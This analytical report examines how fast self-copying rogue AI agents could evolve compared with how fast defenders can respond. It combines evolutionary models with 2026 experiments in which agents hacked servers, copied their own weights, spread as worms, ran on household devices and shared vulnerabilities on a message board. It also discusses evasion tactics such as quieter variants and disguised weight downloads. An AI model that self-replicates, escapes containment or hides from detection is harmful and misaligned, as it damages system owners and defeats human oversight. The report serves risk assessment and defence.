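# Can rogue AI adapt faster than people can respond? Rates of evolution in self-copying AI and the speed of countermeasures

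## What is being compared, and could rogue AI evolve at all?

A rogue AI is an AI system that operates outside the control of anyone entitled to stop it. This report is mainly concerned with AI agents that copy themselves onto other computers without permission. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and carries out tasks using software tools. If the copies differed from one another, those that escaped deletion would leave more descendants, and the population would gradually fill with copies that are hard to find or remove. Bacteria became resistant to antibiotics in this way, and insects to pesticides.

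Defenders need time to respond to a new kind of copy. Somebody has to notice it, work out how it gets past existing defences, build a response and install it where it is needed, while the program keeps copying. Whether rogue AI could adapt faster than people respond therefore depends first of all on how long a copy takes to make further copies and how long defenders take to complete these steps.

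### A small example

A program might run on a hijacked server for one day, start new copies on other servers and then stop. The original and all the copies descended from it form a lineage. The generation time, the average time from the start of one copy to the start of the copies it makes, is one day. A copy's fitness is the average number of copies it makes that survive to do the same, which in this example is 1.5.

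Now suppose that one copy in a thousand has an altered instruction file, which makes it contact other machines less often, so that security software catches it less often. Its own copies inherit the file, which makes it a variant, and its fitness is 1.8. The selection coefficient, written s, is the variant's advantage per generation, measured as the difference in growth on a logarithmic scale:

s = ln 1.8 − ln 1.5 ≈ 0.18

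Each generation multiplies the ratio of variant copies to ordinary ones by 1.8/1.5, or 1.2. The ratio starts at 1 to 999 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 38 generations, or 38 days at one generation per day. With a generation time of one hour, the same change takes 38 hours. Fitness depends on the environment, so on servers without the security software the quieter copies might have no advantage.

### The countermeasure cycle

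The countermeasure cycle is the time from a new variant's first appearance until a defence against it is in place on most targets. It is the sum of four stages:

countermeasure cycle = detection + analysis + development + deployment

The clock starts when the variant appears, so it is already running while nobody knows that there is anything to respond to. Analysis ends when defenders understand the variant, development when they have a working response, and deployment when most of the exposed machines have it. Where teams overlap two stages, only the extra time counts. Dividing the cycle by the generation time gives the number of rounds of selection that fit into one response:

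generations per cycle = countermeasure cycle ÷ generation time

As an illustration, suppose the stages take 3, 2, 5 and 20 days, for a total of 30. The quieter variant, starting at 0.1% of the population, reaches the following shares before the defence is in place.

| Generation time | Generations per cycle | Variant's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 0.12% |
| 1 day | 30 | 19% |
| 12 hours | 60 | 98% |
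| 1 hour | 720 | over 99.99% |

Cutting the generation time from a day to twelve hours takes the variant from a minority to nearly the whole population. The copies would run out of computers long before 720 generations, but the shares still hold if the shortage affects variant and ordinary copies equally. Over one cycle, the ratio of variant to ordinary copies grows by a factor of e^(sG), where G is the number of generations per cycle, so a large advantage s can make up for few generations. Having many generations doesn't help a population with no useful variants.

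### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are enough for natural selection: variation, unequal reproduction and inheritance. In the version quoted in *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich), individuals differ in form and behaviour, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. None of these conditions requires genes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses a looser version of inheritance, called "retention", which requires only that later individuals resemble earlier ones.

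Copied agents easily meet the inheritance condition. A digital copy includes the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and any accompanying files. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists what else can persist from one agent to the next: prompts, memories, tools, code, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model.

Variation is less certain, because digital copying is so accurate. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution, since they multiply at different rates but have no source of mutation. An agent that only makes exact copies of itself also lacks a source of mutation, but an agent can rewrite its own files too. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one uninterrupted run. Useful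 variants therefore seem more likely to arise from changes to the scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions) than from copying errors in the weights.

Copies that differ in anything that affects whether they find machines, pay for them or get caught will almost automatically reproduce at different rates. So agents that copy themselves and edit what their copies inherit can meet all three conditions. This argument is based on how the software works; nobody has yet measured selection in a population of uncontrolled copies.

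Meeting the conditions says nothing about speed. For that, Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Applied to fitness itself, it reads:

change in mean fitness = (variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness) + effect of mutation

The first term is selection's contribution. In the example above, it is about 0.00006 per generation when the variant is one copy in a thousand, and about 0.014 once the variant makes up half the population. Selection is slow when the population varies little, whatever the generation time.

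The second term is the average change in fitness between parents and their offspring. In biology it is usually negative, because most mutations are harmful. Harris models AIs that design their successors and can redesign them completely in a single generation. He shows that, without further assumptions, fitness may not rise and can even fall towards zero. It converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of descendants identical to itself. Agents that mostly make exact copies and only sometimes edit them come close to meeting the second condition. But the model also assumes that humans decide which programs get computing resources, which fits these agents badly.

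### The case that selection will act on AI

Hendrycks's argument is mainly about AI that people deploy on purpose. Companies and armed forces compete, hand over more decisions to AI agents and keep the versions that win. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will sometimes do better. Hendrycks expects many rounds of this selection to favour "selfish" agents, meaning agents whose behaviour spreads their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend it.

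Hendrycks writes that AIs could modify their code hundreds or thousands of times per hour, and could go through several generations in minutes and millions or billions in a human lifetime. These figures come from a scenario that Hendrycks calls hypothetical, and no calculation supports them.

"Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution", by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. Evidence for the second kind comes from digital evolution experiments such as Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than thirty years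 ago and which The Brighter Side of News describes in *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. In Tierra, small self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Parasites evolved that used their neighbours' copying code, hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Tierra shows that software can evolve without anyone setting a goal for it, though its programs were far simpler than an AI agent and ran in a closed system.

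The paper's case for speed rests on how variants arise. Evolution in living things depends mostly on random mutations. An AI system could write what it has learned into the version it passes on, merge useful changes from several models, or search public code for a function it lacks and add it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this last route to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming" in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. These mechanisms are good reasons to expect more useful changes per generation than in biology, but they don't determine how long a generation lasts.

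Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue, in a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that any containment that isn't fully effective selects for the ability to get round it. In the small example, suppose a new filter cuts the fitness of ordinary copies from 1.5 to 0.5, but that of the quieter variant only from 1.8 to 1.5. The variant's selection coefficient rises from 0.18 to about 1.1. Within seven generations, a population of 999 ordinary copies and one variant shrinks to about 8 ordinary copies and, on average, 17 of the variant. The population has fallen by more than 97%, but most of the remaining copies are the variant, which still grows by half every day.

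The same arithmetic shows that a defence can eliminate the population without being "fully effective", that is, without catching every copy. If it holds the fitness of every existing variant below one, the population dies out unless a new variant with fitness above one arises before the last copies are gone.

### Domestic and feral AI

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this. Dog breeding satisfies them too, yet it has produced many meek, obedient breeds, because people kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-5 came about because people decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself with slight variations. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of a shift in meaning,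 because his argument starts from Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers breeding, but reaches conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reply that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which don't affect whether people can control the animal, while developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which does. Boudry answers that chess programs have long outplayed every grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. This is not very reassuring, because a chess program can only play chess, while an agent with network access has the means to resist control if its behaviour ever tends that way. Boudry has a stronger case with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, which the PNAS paper presents as a step towards an ecosystem. People chose the coding tests that determine which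 agents produce successors, so this is still breeding. *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry's answer to a later exchange in PNAS, argues more generally that once a model is in use, its future spread does not depend at all on how well it deceives anyone.

The reply is much weaker for copies already outside human control, as Boudry and Friederich largely concede. They count an AI as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, which by definition excludes a self-copying agent that nobody supervises. They call such an agent "feral" and accept that blind selection could take over if there is also a source of variation. Boudry thinks that feral AI will probably be released at some point, by accident or malice, and that it would be very hard to eradicate.

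Two of their points still apply after an AI escapes. First, a capable agent might plan its own changes, so its evolution would not be blind. This matters for predicting what goals it would end up with, but it gives little reason to expect slower adaptation. A planned change can reach a working variant sooner than a random one, and takedowns remove some copies and miss others however the differences between them arose. Second, Boudry notes that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had spread in wild animals for a very long time, while every AI system so far has been under human care. A newly escaped agent would begin with no history of selection for surviving on its own, though it would have the programming skills its developers gave it.

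Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which defenders catch up long before every computer is infected. This forecast depends on rogue AI going through few enough generations in each countermeasure cycle for defenders to catch up, which is the point in dispute.

### What exists now, and what nobody has calculated

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining population of rogue AI. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts the year's incidents by type, using an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face as its running example. AI agents have broken into other people's systems and out of the environments meant to hold them. Sourbut considers full escape still hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), which objects to the word "rogue" as anthropomorphic,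 counted three major break-outs by early September. At the end of October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported a warning from the AI company Anthropic that self-replicating AI would come soon.

AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, in one case by exploiting security holes in the host machines. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who cite these experiments in *Reply to Boudry*, add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". A population of self-copying AI that was good at hiding could exist unnoticed, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence of absence than it would be for something conspicuous.

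Writers on both sides seldom calculate rates. Harris counts generations but doesn't say how long each one takes. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) is another partial exception. It models how many collaborating agents a population needs for its growth to take off. Hendrycks's range shows how much the missing numbers matter. A million generations in an eighty-year lifetime means one every 42 minutes, and a billion means one every two and a half seconds. Over a thirty-day countermeasure cycle, the first rate gives about a thousand generations and the second about a million, while an agent that needed a month to establish each new copy would complete only one.

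## How long does an AI lineage take to copy itself?

Experiments published in 2026 put the generation time of a self-copying agent anywhere from under an hour to more than a day. The short times come from powerful servers that researchers had prepared, the long ones from an imitation office network and from cheap household devices. No experiment covered everything a rogue AI would have to do, so it helps to split a generation into stages:

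generation time = finding a host + gaining access + moving the weights + getting the model to run + starting the next attempt

A host is a computer on which a copy can run. An agent can break into a host or rent one, and the new host can download the weights from a public site instead of receiving them from the parent. Running the model requires installing the right software and fitting the model to the hardware, which may take several tries. The last stage is short if the new copy starts its own search immediately, but an agent that stays inactive to avoid notice could extend it to weeks. The total includes time spent on failed attempts, because it is measured until a new copy starts.

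In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested similar skills one at a time in a set of tasks called RepliBench. The best models of the time did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies on it and to keep their access. A year later, several models could do the whole sequence on easy targets.

### Prepared servers: under an hour

The shortest time comes from Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set up four cloud servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a data-centre GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. They gave a single prompt to an agent on the first server. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) with 27 billion parameters, or weights. It broke into the second server, copied its weights,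 scaffold and prompt there and started a new agent, which went on to the third. The chain of three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, or about 54 minutes per generation. Across the study, one copy took 30 to 60 minutes.

But most attempts in the study failed. The table shows results for the first target and excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
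|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0% |
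| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. A lineage started by Opus 4.6 could not keep up its 81% success rate, because the first descendant would be a Qwen model with a Qwen model's skills. Air and colleagues included the Claude and GPT models to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they catch up. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Casanova-Mazet, who considers the speed of improvement new. Within a year, success rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

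Breaking in was often easier than getting a copy running. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but moved the weights in only 8 and got a working model in 2. Qwen3.6-27B took control in 28 of its 48 runs and moved the weights in 27, but failed to start the model in 11 of those. In a chain of copies, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Each target had a different weakness, so the copies themselves may not have been any less able.

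Each target had one simple security hole and no defences. The prompt also named the machine to attack, which removed almost all of the first stage, the search for a target. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable GPU servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, since few servers on the open internet have suitable GPUs. The 54 minutes therefore covers only the last four stages under easy conditions, and the search could easily take longer than all four together.

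### A mixed network: about a day and a half

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, included the time spent searching for targets, at least within one network. They built a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, and used an open-weight model to work out how to attack each target. In each of 15 seven-day runs, they released the worm from a single machine into an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 hosts, including servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. On average the worm copied itself to 20.4 hosts and reached a depth of 5.1 generations, with a maximum of 7. Dividing seven days by 5.1 gives about 1.4 days per generation.

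Only hosts with a GPU ran the model. Copies on weaker machines sent their queries to those hosts, and at the start of each run, GPU machines outside the network did all the reasoning. Many of the copies therefore never had to transfer any weights, so the slower pace probably came from finding targets and breaking into them. Guan and colleagues describe the individual attacks as fragile, but the worm succeeded because its copies kept retrying difficult targets until an attack worked.

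The figure of 1.4 days is a rough estimate, because depth measures only the longest line of descent. Suppose every copy makes one new copy a day and never stops. After seven days there are 128 copies and the longest line has seven generations, which suggests one day per generation. But many parents had already been running for several days when they made a copy, and their average age over all 127 copying events is about 1.9 days. The longest line runs through the quickest copies, so dividing the elapsed time by its depth gives too short a generation time.

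A small network can cause the opposite error. If the deepest copies had started on day five and the worm had then run out of machines it could enter, the same 5.1 generations would have taken about one day each.

The test conditions also favoured fast copying. Every host had at least one security hole and no active defences, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. A real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones, and an agent trying to stay unnoticed would probably have to work more slowly.

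### Household devices: a day or more

GPU servers are scarce, but there are millions of poorly secured household devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a report from Anthropic, examines whether a lineage could run on these devices instead and estimates a doubling time of days. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the time for each copy as a day or more.

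The copying time is an estimate, because no AI has yet copied itself from one IoT device to another and kept going. The report combines two main experiments. In the first, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran one model with 26 billion parameters across all of them, because no single box had enough memory. To make this possible, they stored each parameter in fewer bits, which is called quantisation, and gave each box one piece of the model (Slashdot, *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices*, 2026).

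*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the model worked, but at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day. If setting up one copy took 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, an illustrative figure, writing them would take about three days. On hardware this slow, most of the copying time is spent running the model.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes the second experiment, which tested copying in a simulated network of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, with a worm on one of them. Of the open-weight models in the test, only GLM-5.2, a larger one, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes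 when they had to do them in order. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had engineered the test to succeed. They launched the AI programs with their own software, instructed them to spread, and used target machines that required no login. The missing login matters most for speed because it removed the second stage. Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound and write that they don't yet have a full rogue replicator.

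When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model also rose across generations, from 45% to as high as 84%. If each attempt has the same, independent chance of success, this cuts the average number of attempts per success from 2.2 to 1.2, which shortens the generation time without faster hardware.

Even a very large population of such devices would have little computing power. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), infected more than two million machines, mostly cheap TV boxes. Stanciuc reports that a network of that size would have about the computing power of 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. The larger Qwen model in the Palisade experiments needs two H100s, so the entire botnet would match only about 20 servers running that model.

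### A range instead of one figure

The experiments used different hardware and included different stages, so an average of their results would not describe any real situation. The last column below applies each copying time to the 30-day countermeasure cycle from the earlier example.

| Setting | Generation time | Stage likely to take longest in practice | Generations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
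| GPU servers (Air and colleagues) | 54 minutes, without the search | Finding a host | Up to about 800 |
| Mixed network (Guan and colleagues) | About 1.4 days | Finding and entering a host | About 22 |
| Household devices (Zhou and Freeman) | A day or more, estimated | Running the model | 30 or fewer |

A real lineage could use all three kinds of host. It would grow fastest on GPU servers, but those would run out first, and later generations would have to use slower machines. A lineage that took 54 minutes per generation at first would therefore be unlikely to complete 800 generations in a month.

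### From generation time to doubling time

Generation time alone doesn't determine how fast a population grows. Let T be the generation time and R the number of copies running at the end of a generation for each one running at the start. A population that starts with N₀ copies then has, after time t,

N(t) = N₀ × R^(t/T)

It has doubled when R^(t/T) = 2. Taking logarithms gives

doubling time = T × ln 2 ÷ ln R

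In the first section's example, where T is 1 day and R is 1.5, the population doubles every 1.7 days. If R is 2, the doubling time equals the generation time, and if R is 1.1, doubling takes more than a week. At R = 1 the population stays the same size. Takedowns lower R, so they can lengthen the doubling time or make the population shrink even if copying is as quick as before.

The formula can also take account of failed attempts. Suppose that every copy keeps running and makes one attempt after another, each with probability p of producing a working copy. Then R = 1 + p, and T is the length of one attempt. With Palisade's 54 minutes and three success rates from the same study, the doubling times are:

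| Success rate per attempt | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 81% | 63 minutes |
| 33% | 2.2 hours |
| 6% | 11 hours |

These figures assume unlimited hosts, no takedowns and failures that take as long as successes. Air and colleagues did not observe these figures. In their chain, only the newest copy attacked anything, so there were four copies after three generations. There would have been eight if every copy had kept attacking at the same pace and always succeeded.

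Guan and colleagues' worm branched, and its doubling time can be estimated from the number of copies instead of the depth of the tree. It grew from 1 copy to about 21 in seven days, which is 4.4 doublings, or one every 1.6 days on average. Growth was probably faster at first, while most of the network was still uninfected.

For household devices, Nolan reports a doubling every few days. If an attempt takes one day and the population doubles every three days, R is 1.26 and about one attempt in four succeeds. At that rate, growing from one device to two million, the size of the Kimwolf botnet, would take 21 doublings, or nine weeks.

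### Are the files too large to move unnoticed?

Unlike a conventional worm, which can be tiny, an AI worm has to bring a model with it or fetch one. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade study takes up about 119 gigabytes. A common objection is that nobody could move such files between machines unnoticed. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's researchers count a version of this among the defenders' advantages, because internet providers could detect a spreading model sending large files between home devices that normally have no contact, and quarantine the affected customers.

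How strong the objection is depends on the model's size and the connection speed. In the table, 20 megabits per second represents a modest home upload speed and 1 gigabit per second represents a server's connection. The sizes given for the models with 9 and 26 billion parameters assume four bits per parameter.

| Parameters | File size | Time at 20 megabits per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
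|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.77 GB | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 30 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 26 billion | 13 GB | 1.4 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| 122 billion | 119 GB | 13 hours | 16 minutes |

Even the largest of these files can be moved within a data centre in minutes, and large transfers are routine there. Air and colleagues list large transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning as signs that could reveal a self-copying agent, but note that legitimate AI work looks much the same. Their agents also varied the transfer method between runs, which makes a simple detection rule less useful.

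A parent does not always have to send the file itself. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent had the new host download the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. On a home network, this would probably attract less attention than copying between devices, because a TV box receiving several gigabytes looks like it is playing a film, but sending that much to a stranger's house does not. However, the lineage then relies on a site whose operator can see the downloads and block them, at least until the copies find the same file elsewhere.

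Some copies can also work without their own weights, as those on the weaker machines did in the worm experiment. They avoid the one large transfer but must keep sending messages to a GPU host, and they stop working if no such host is left.

The remaining reply is that models are getting smaller. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer with 4 GB of memory. The file was 768 megabytes, and the model wrote about 13 tokens per second, some thirty times faster than the one on the TV boxes. It passed six of eight simple checks. In one failure, Saxton gave it a list of three devices it could control, and it issued a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. A version with 4 billion parameters would not fit in the computer's spare memory.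 So in October 2026, a model small enough to pass unnoticed over a home connection was easy to run but could not yet carry out the whole copying process.

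## How fast can a lineage produce and test new variants?

Besides generation time, the speed of adaptation depends on how often useful variants arise and how quickly they spread.

### Supply and early loss

The mutation supply is the number of new beneficial variants that arise in a population per generation:

mutation supply = N × U

Here N is the number of copies and U is the chance that a new copy carries a new beneficial change. With 10,000 copies and a U of 0.001, ten beneficial variants arise per generation. Nobody has measured U for AI agents, so 0.001 is only an illustration.

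Random changes to code rarely help. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built tiny language models that reproduce by writing out the program that trains their offspring. Of 60 offspring sampled over three generations, 43 were exact copies. The other 17 contained copying errors, and none of them could reproduce. An agent that edits its files on purpose should do better, but how much better is unknown.

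Most beneficial variants also disappear soon after they arise. A new variant starts as a single copy, and a takedown can hit that copy by chance, whatever its advantages. Suppose that the population is steady in size and that the number of surviving copies each parent leaves varies at random around its average (a Poisson distribution). A variant with a selection coefficient of 0.1 leaves 1.105 copies on average, and its chance π of founding a lasting lineage satisfies

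1 − π = e^(−1.105π)

The equation gives a survival chance of about 18%, so roughly eight of the ten variants in each generation vanish. Only variants that become established add to the long-run speed of adaptation, as *The evolutionary origin of the universal distribution of mutation fitness effect* points out for biological populations. Early loss matters less while a population is growing. For the quieter variant in the first section, which leaves 1.8 copies on average, the same equation gives a 73% chance of survival.

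### How long a variant takes to spread

Once a variant is established, its odds (the ratio of variant copies to all others) grow by a factor of e^s per generation. The time it needs is therefore

generations = ln(final odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ s

With s at 0.1, a variant takes ln(9,999) ÷ 0.1, or about 92 generations, to grow from 1 copy in 10,000 to half the population. That is 3.5 days at 54 minutes per generation and three months at one day per generation. The table gives the same calculation for other advantages. The last row uses the quieter variant's advantage after defenders introduced a new filter.

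| s | Generations | At 54 minutes each | At 1 day each | At 1.4 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 921 | 35 days | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3.5 days | 3 months | 4 months |
| 1.1 | 8 | 8 hours | 8 days | 12 days |

The formula can also be solved for the smallest advantage that would carry a variant from 1 in 10,000 to half the population within a 30-day countermeasure cycle. At 54 minutes per generation, the variant needs to leave only about 1% more copies than its rivals. With one-day generations it needs to leave 36% more, and with 1.4-day generations 54% more, so a slow lineage can make little use of small improvements before defenders respond.

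### Clonal interference

These spread times assume that the variant competes only with ordinary copies. In the example, though, ten new beneficial variants arise per generation. During the 92 generations one of them takes to reach half the population, about 920 others appear, and about 170 of those survive early loss. If copies can't exchange code or notes, variants in different lineages can't combine, and most of them lose to a competitor. Biologists call this clonal interference, and Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski worked out its mathematics in 1998. The winning lineages are usually those that gain a second beneficial change on top of the first.

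Because of this competition, a larger population adapts only slightly faster. In 2007 Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, showed that the speed of adaptation grows only with the logarithm of population size and of mutation rate. Their formula for the speed v, the rise in average log fitness per generation, is approximately

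v ≈ s² × [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] ÷ [ln(s/U)]²

It applies when many beneficial variants compete in a large population of constant size, all with the same advantage s, and U is much smaller than s.

| Copies (N) | Beneficial rate (U) | Advantage (s) | Speed per generation (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0043 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0087 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.014 |

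Increasing the number of copies a hundredfold only doubles the speed of adaptation, while doubling the advantage of each variant more than triples it. Generation time has an even stronger effect, because the speed per day is the speed per generation, v, divided by the generation time in days. Cutting a generation from one day to 54 minutes makes adaptation 27 times as fast.

The first row of the table implies that over a 30-day cycle, fitness would rise 14% at one generation per day and more than thirtyfold at one generation every 54 minutes. The second figure is surely too high, because the formula assumes that equally good improvements never run out.

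The formula also suggests which parts of an agent would change most. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* applies it to organisms whose traits fall into separate modules. When changes to two modules are equally useful, each module's share of the improvement matches its share of the mutation supply. If equally useful changes arose nine times as often in an agent's instruction files as in its code, the instruction files would account for nine-tenths of the improvement.

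### What changes when copies share solutions

Bacteria can partly escape clonal interference by exchanging genes. In *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, Cooper (2007) gave *Escherichia coli* a plasmid, a loop of DNA that carries genes from one cell to another. Gene exchange sped up adaptation at both high and low mutation rates, but the boost was about three times as large at the high rate, where beneficial mutations competed with each other. One beneficial mutation that appeared in six of the high-rate populations took longer to spread where the bacteria could not exchange genes.

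AI agents can easily exchange solutions. *Ecology of AI Agents* reports that during the Hugging Face incident, agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure, where they shared the vulnerabilities they had found and coordinated attacks. A copy that reads a working solution on such a board can add it to those it already has, so discoveries from different lineages don't have to compete.

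With the earlier numbers, if all copies could adopt every established variant and the benefits added up, average log fitness would rise by at most 10 × 0.18 × 0.1, or 0.18 per generation, about forty times the 0.0043 from Desai and Fisher's formula. The real gain would be smaller because some solutions don't work together. Copies of one model are also especially likely to discover the same thing, so 10,000 of them amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent attempts.

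Sharing also brings risks for the copies. Defenders who find the message board can read the solutions and may be able to trace the copies that visit it. Lo and Zhao (2026) write in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI systems with the same weights and infrastructure can fail together. One patch can also stop all the copies if they all adopt the same trick.

### Computing power as the limit

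Copies need hardware, which limits N. A commenter on *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong, expected "a few million instances at most", because models with roughly human-level skills would be too large to run in greater numbers. If the hardware were weak and each copy needed fifteen TV boxes, as in the Anthropic experiment, a botnet of two million boxes could run only about 130,000 copies.

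This disagreement matters less for the speed of adaptation than it seems to. With s at 0.1 and U at 0.001, Desai and Fisher's formula gives a rate of adaptation of 0.0068 per generation for 130,000 copies and 0.0097 for three million. Both ceilings on the number of copies also rise as capable models get smaller. Air and colleagues note that the 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself from server to server is small enough to run on a high-end consumer graphics card. They also cite the AI Security Institute's finding that measured self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though the institute saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously.

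Hardware also determines how long it takes to test a variant. Suppose an agent has rewritten part of its code and has to test whether the new version can still find a machine, break in and start a copy. A trial run of 100,000 tokens would be reasonable for this test. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents on locally run models solved 32 of 62 engineering tasks with a limit of 230,000 output tokens, and significantly fewer with half that limit.

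The TV boxes would take about three days to write 100,000 tokens, as calculated earlier. *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026) measured 17.6 to 33 tokens per second for three open-weight models, including one with 26 billion parameters and one with 35 billion, on a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory. *Exstill* (2026) gives 2.15 milliseconds per token on one Nvidia B300, a data-centre chip. At that rate, it would take 266 seconds to write the 123,677 tokens that an agent wrote in eight customer-service tasks.

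| Hardware | Time to write 100,000 tokens | Tests in 30 days, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen TV boxes | 3 days | 10 |
| Laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory | 50 to 95 minutes | 460 to 860 |
| One Nvidia B300 | 3.6 minutes | 12,000 |

A single B300 could run as many tests as about 18,000 TV boxes. This comparison uses different models and excludes time spent reading and waiting for other machines to respond.

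An agent can also skip the test, release the variant and see whether it survives. This takes no extra computing time, but every failure uses up a copy and may show defenders what the lineage is trying.

### Four ways to adapt

A lineage can use a given amount of computing power in different ways. In blind change, variants arise without regard to what would help, and selection keeps those that happen to work. In inherited learning, a copy improves through experience and passes the improvement on, for example in its notes. In directed search, an agent creates several variants, tests them and keeps the best. An agent can also reason its way round an obstacle while it runs, without changing anything its copies inherit.

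Run-time reasoning is the quickest response to a new obstacle because it needs no generations. The worm that Guan and colleagues built worked out its attacks this way. But every copy that meets the same obstacle has to solve it again. If a solution takes 100,000 tokens, a copy running on a TV box takes three days to find it, while a copy that inherits a note with the answer loses almost no time. Reasoning therefore becomes much more valuable to a lineage once its copies write down the results.

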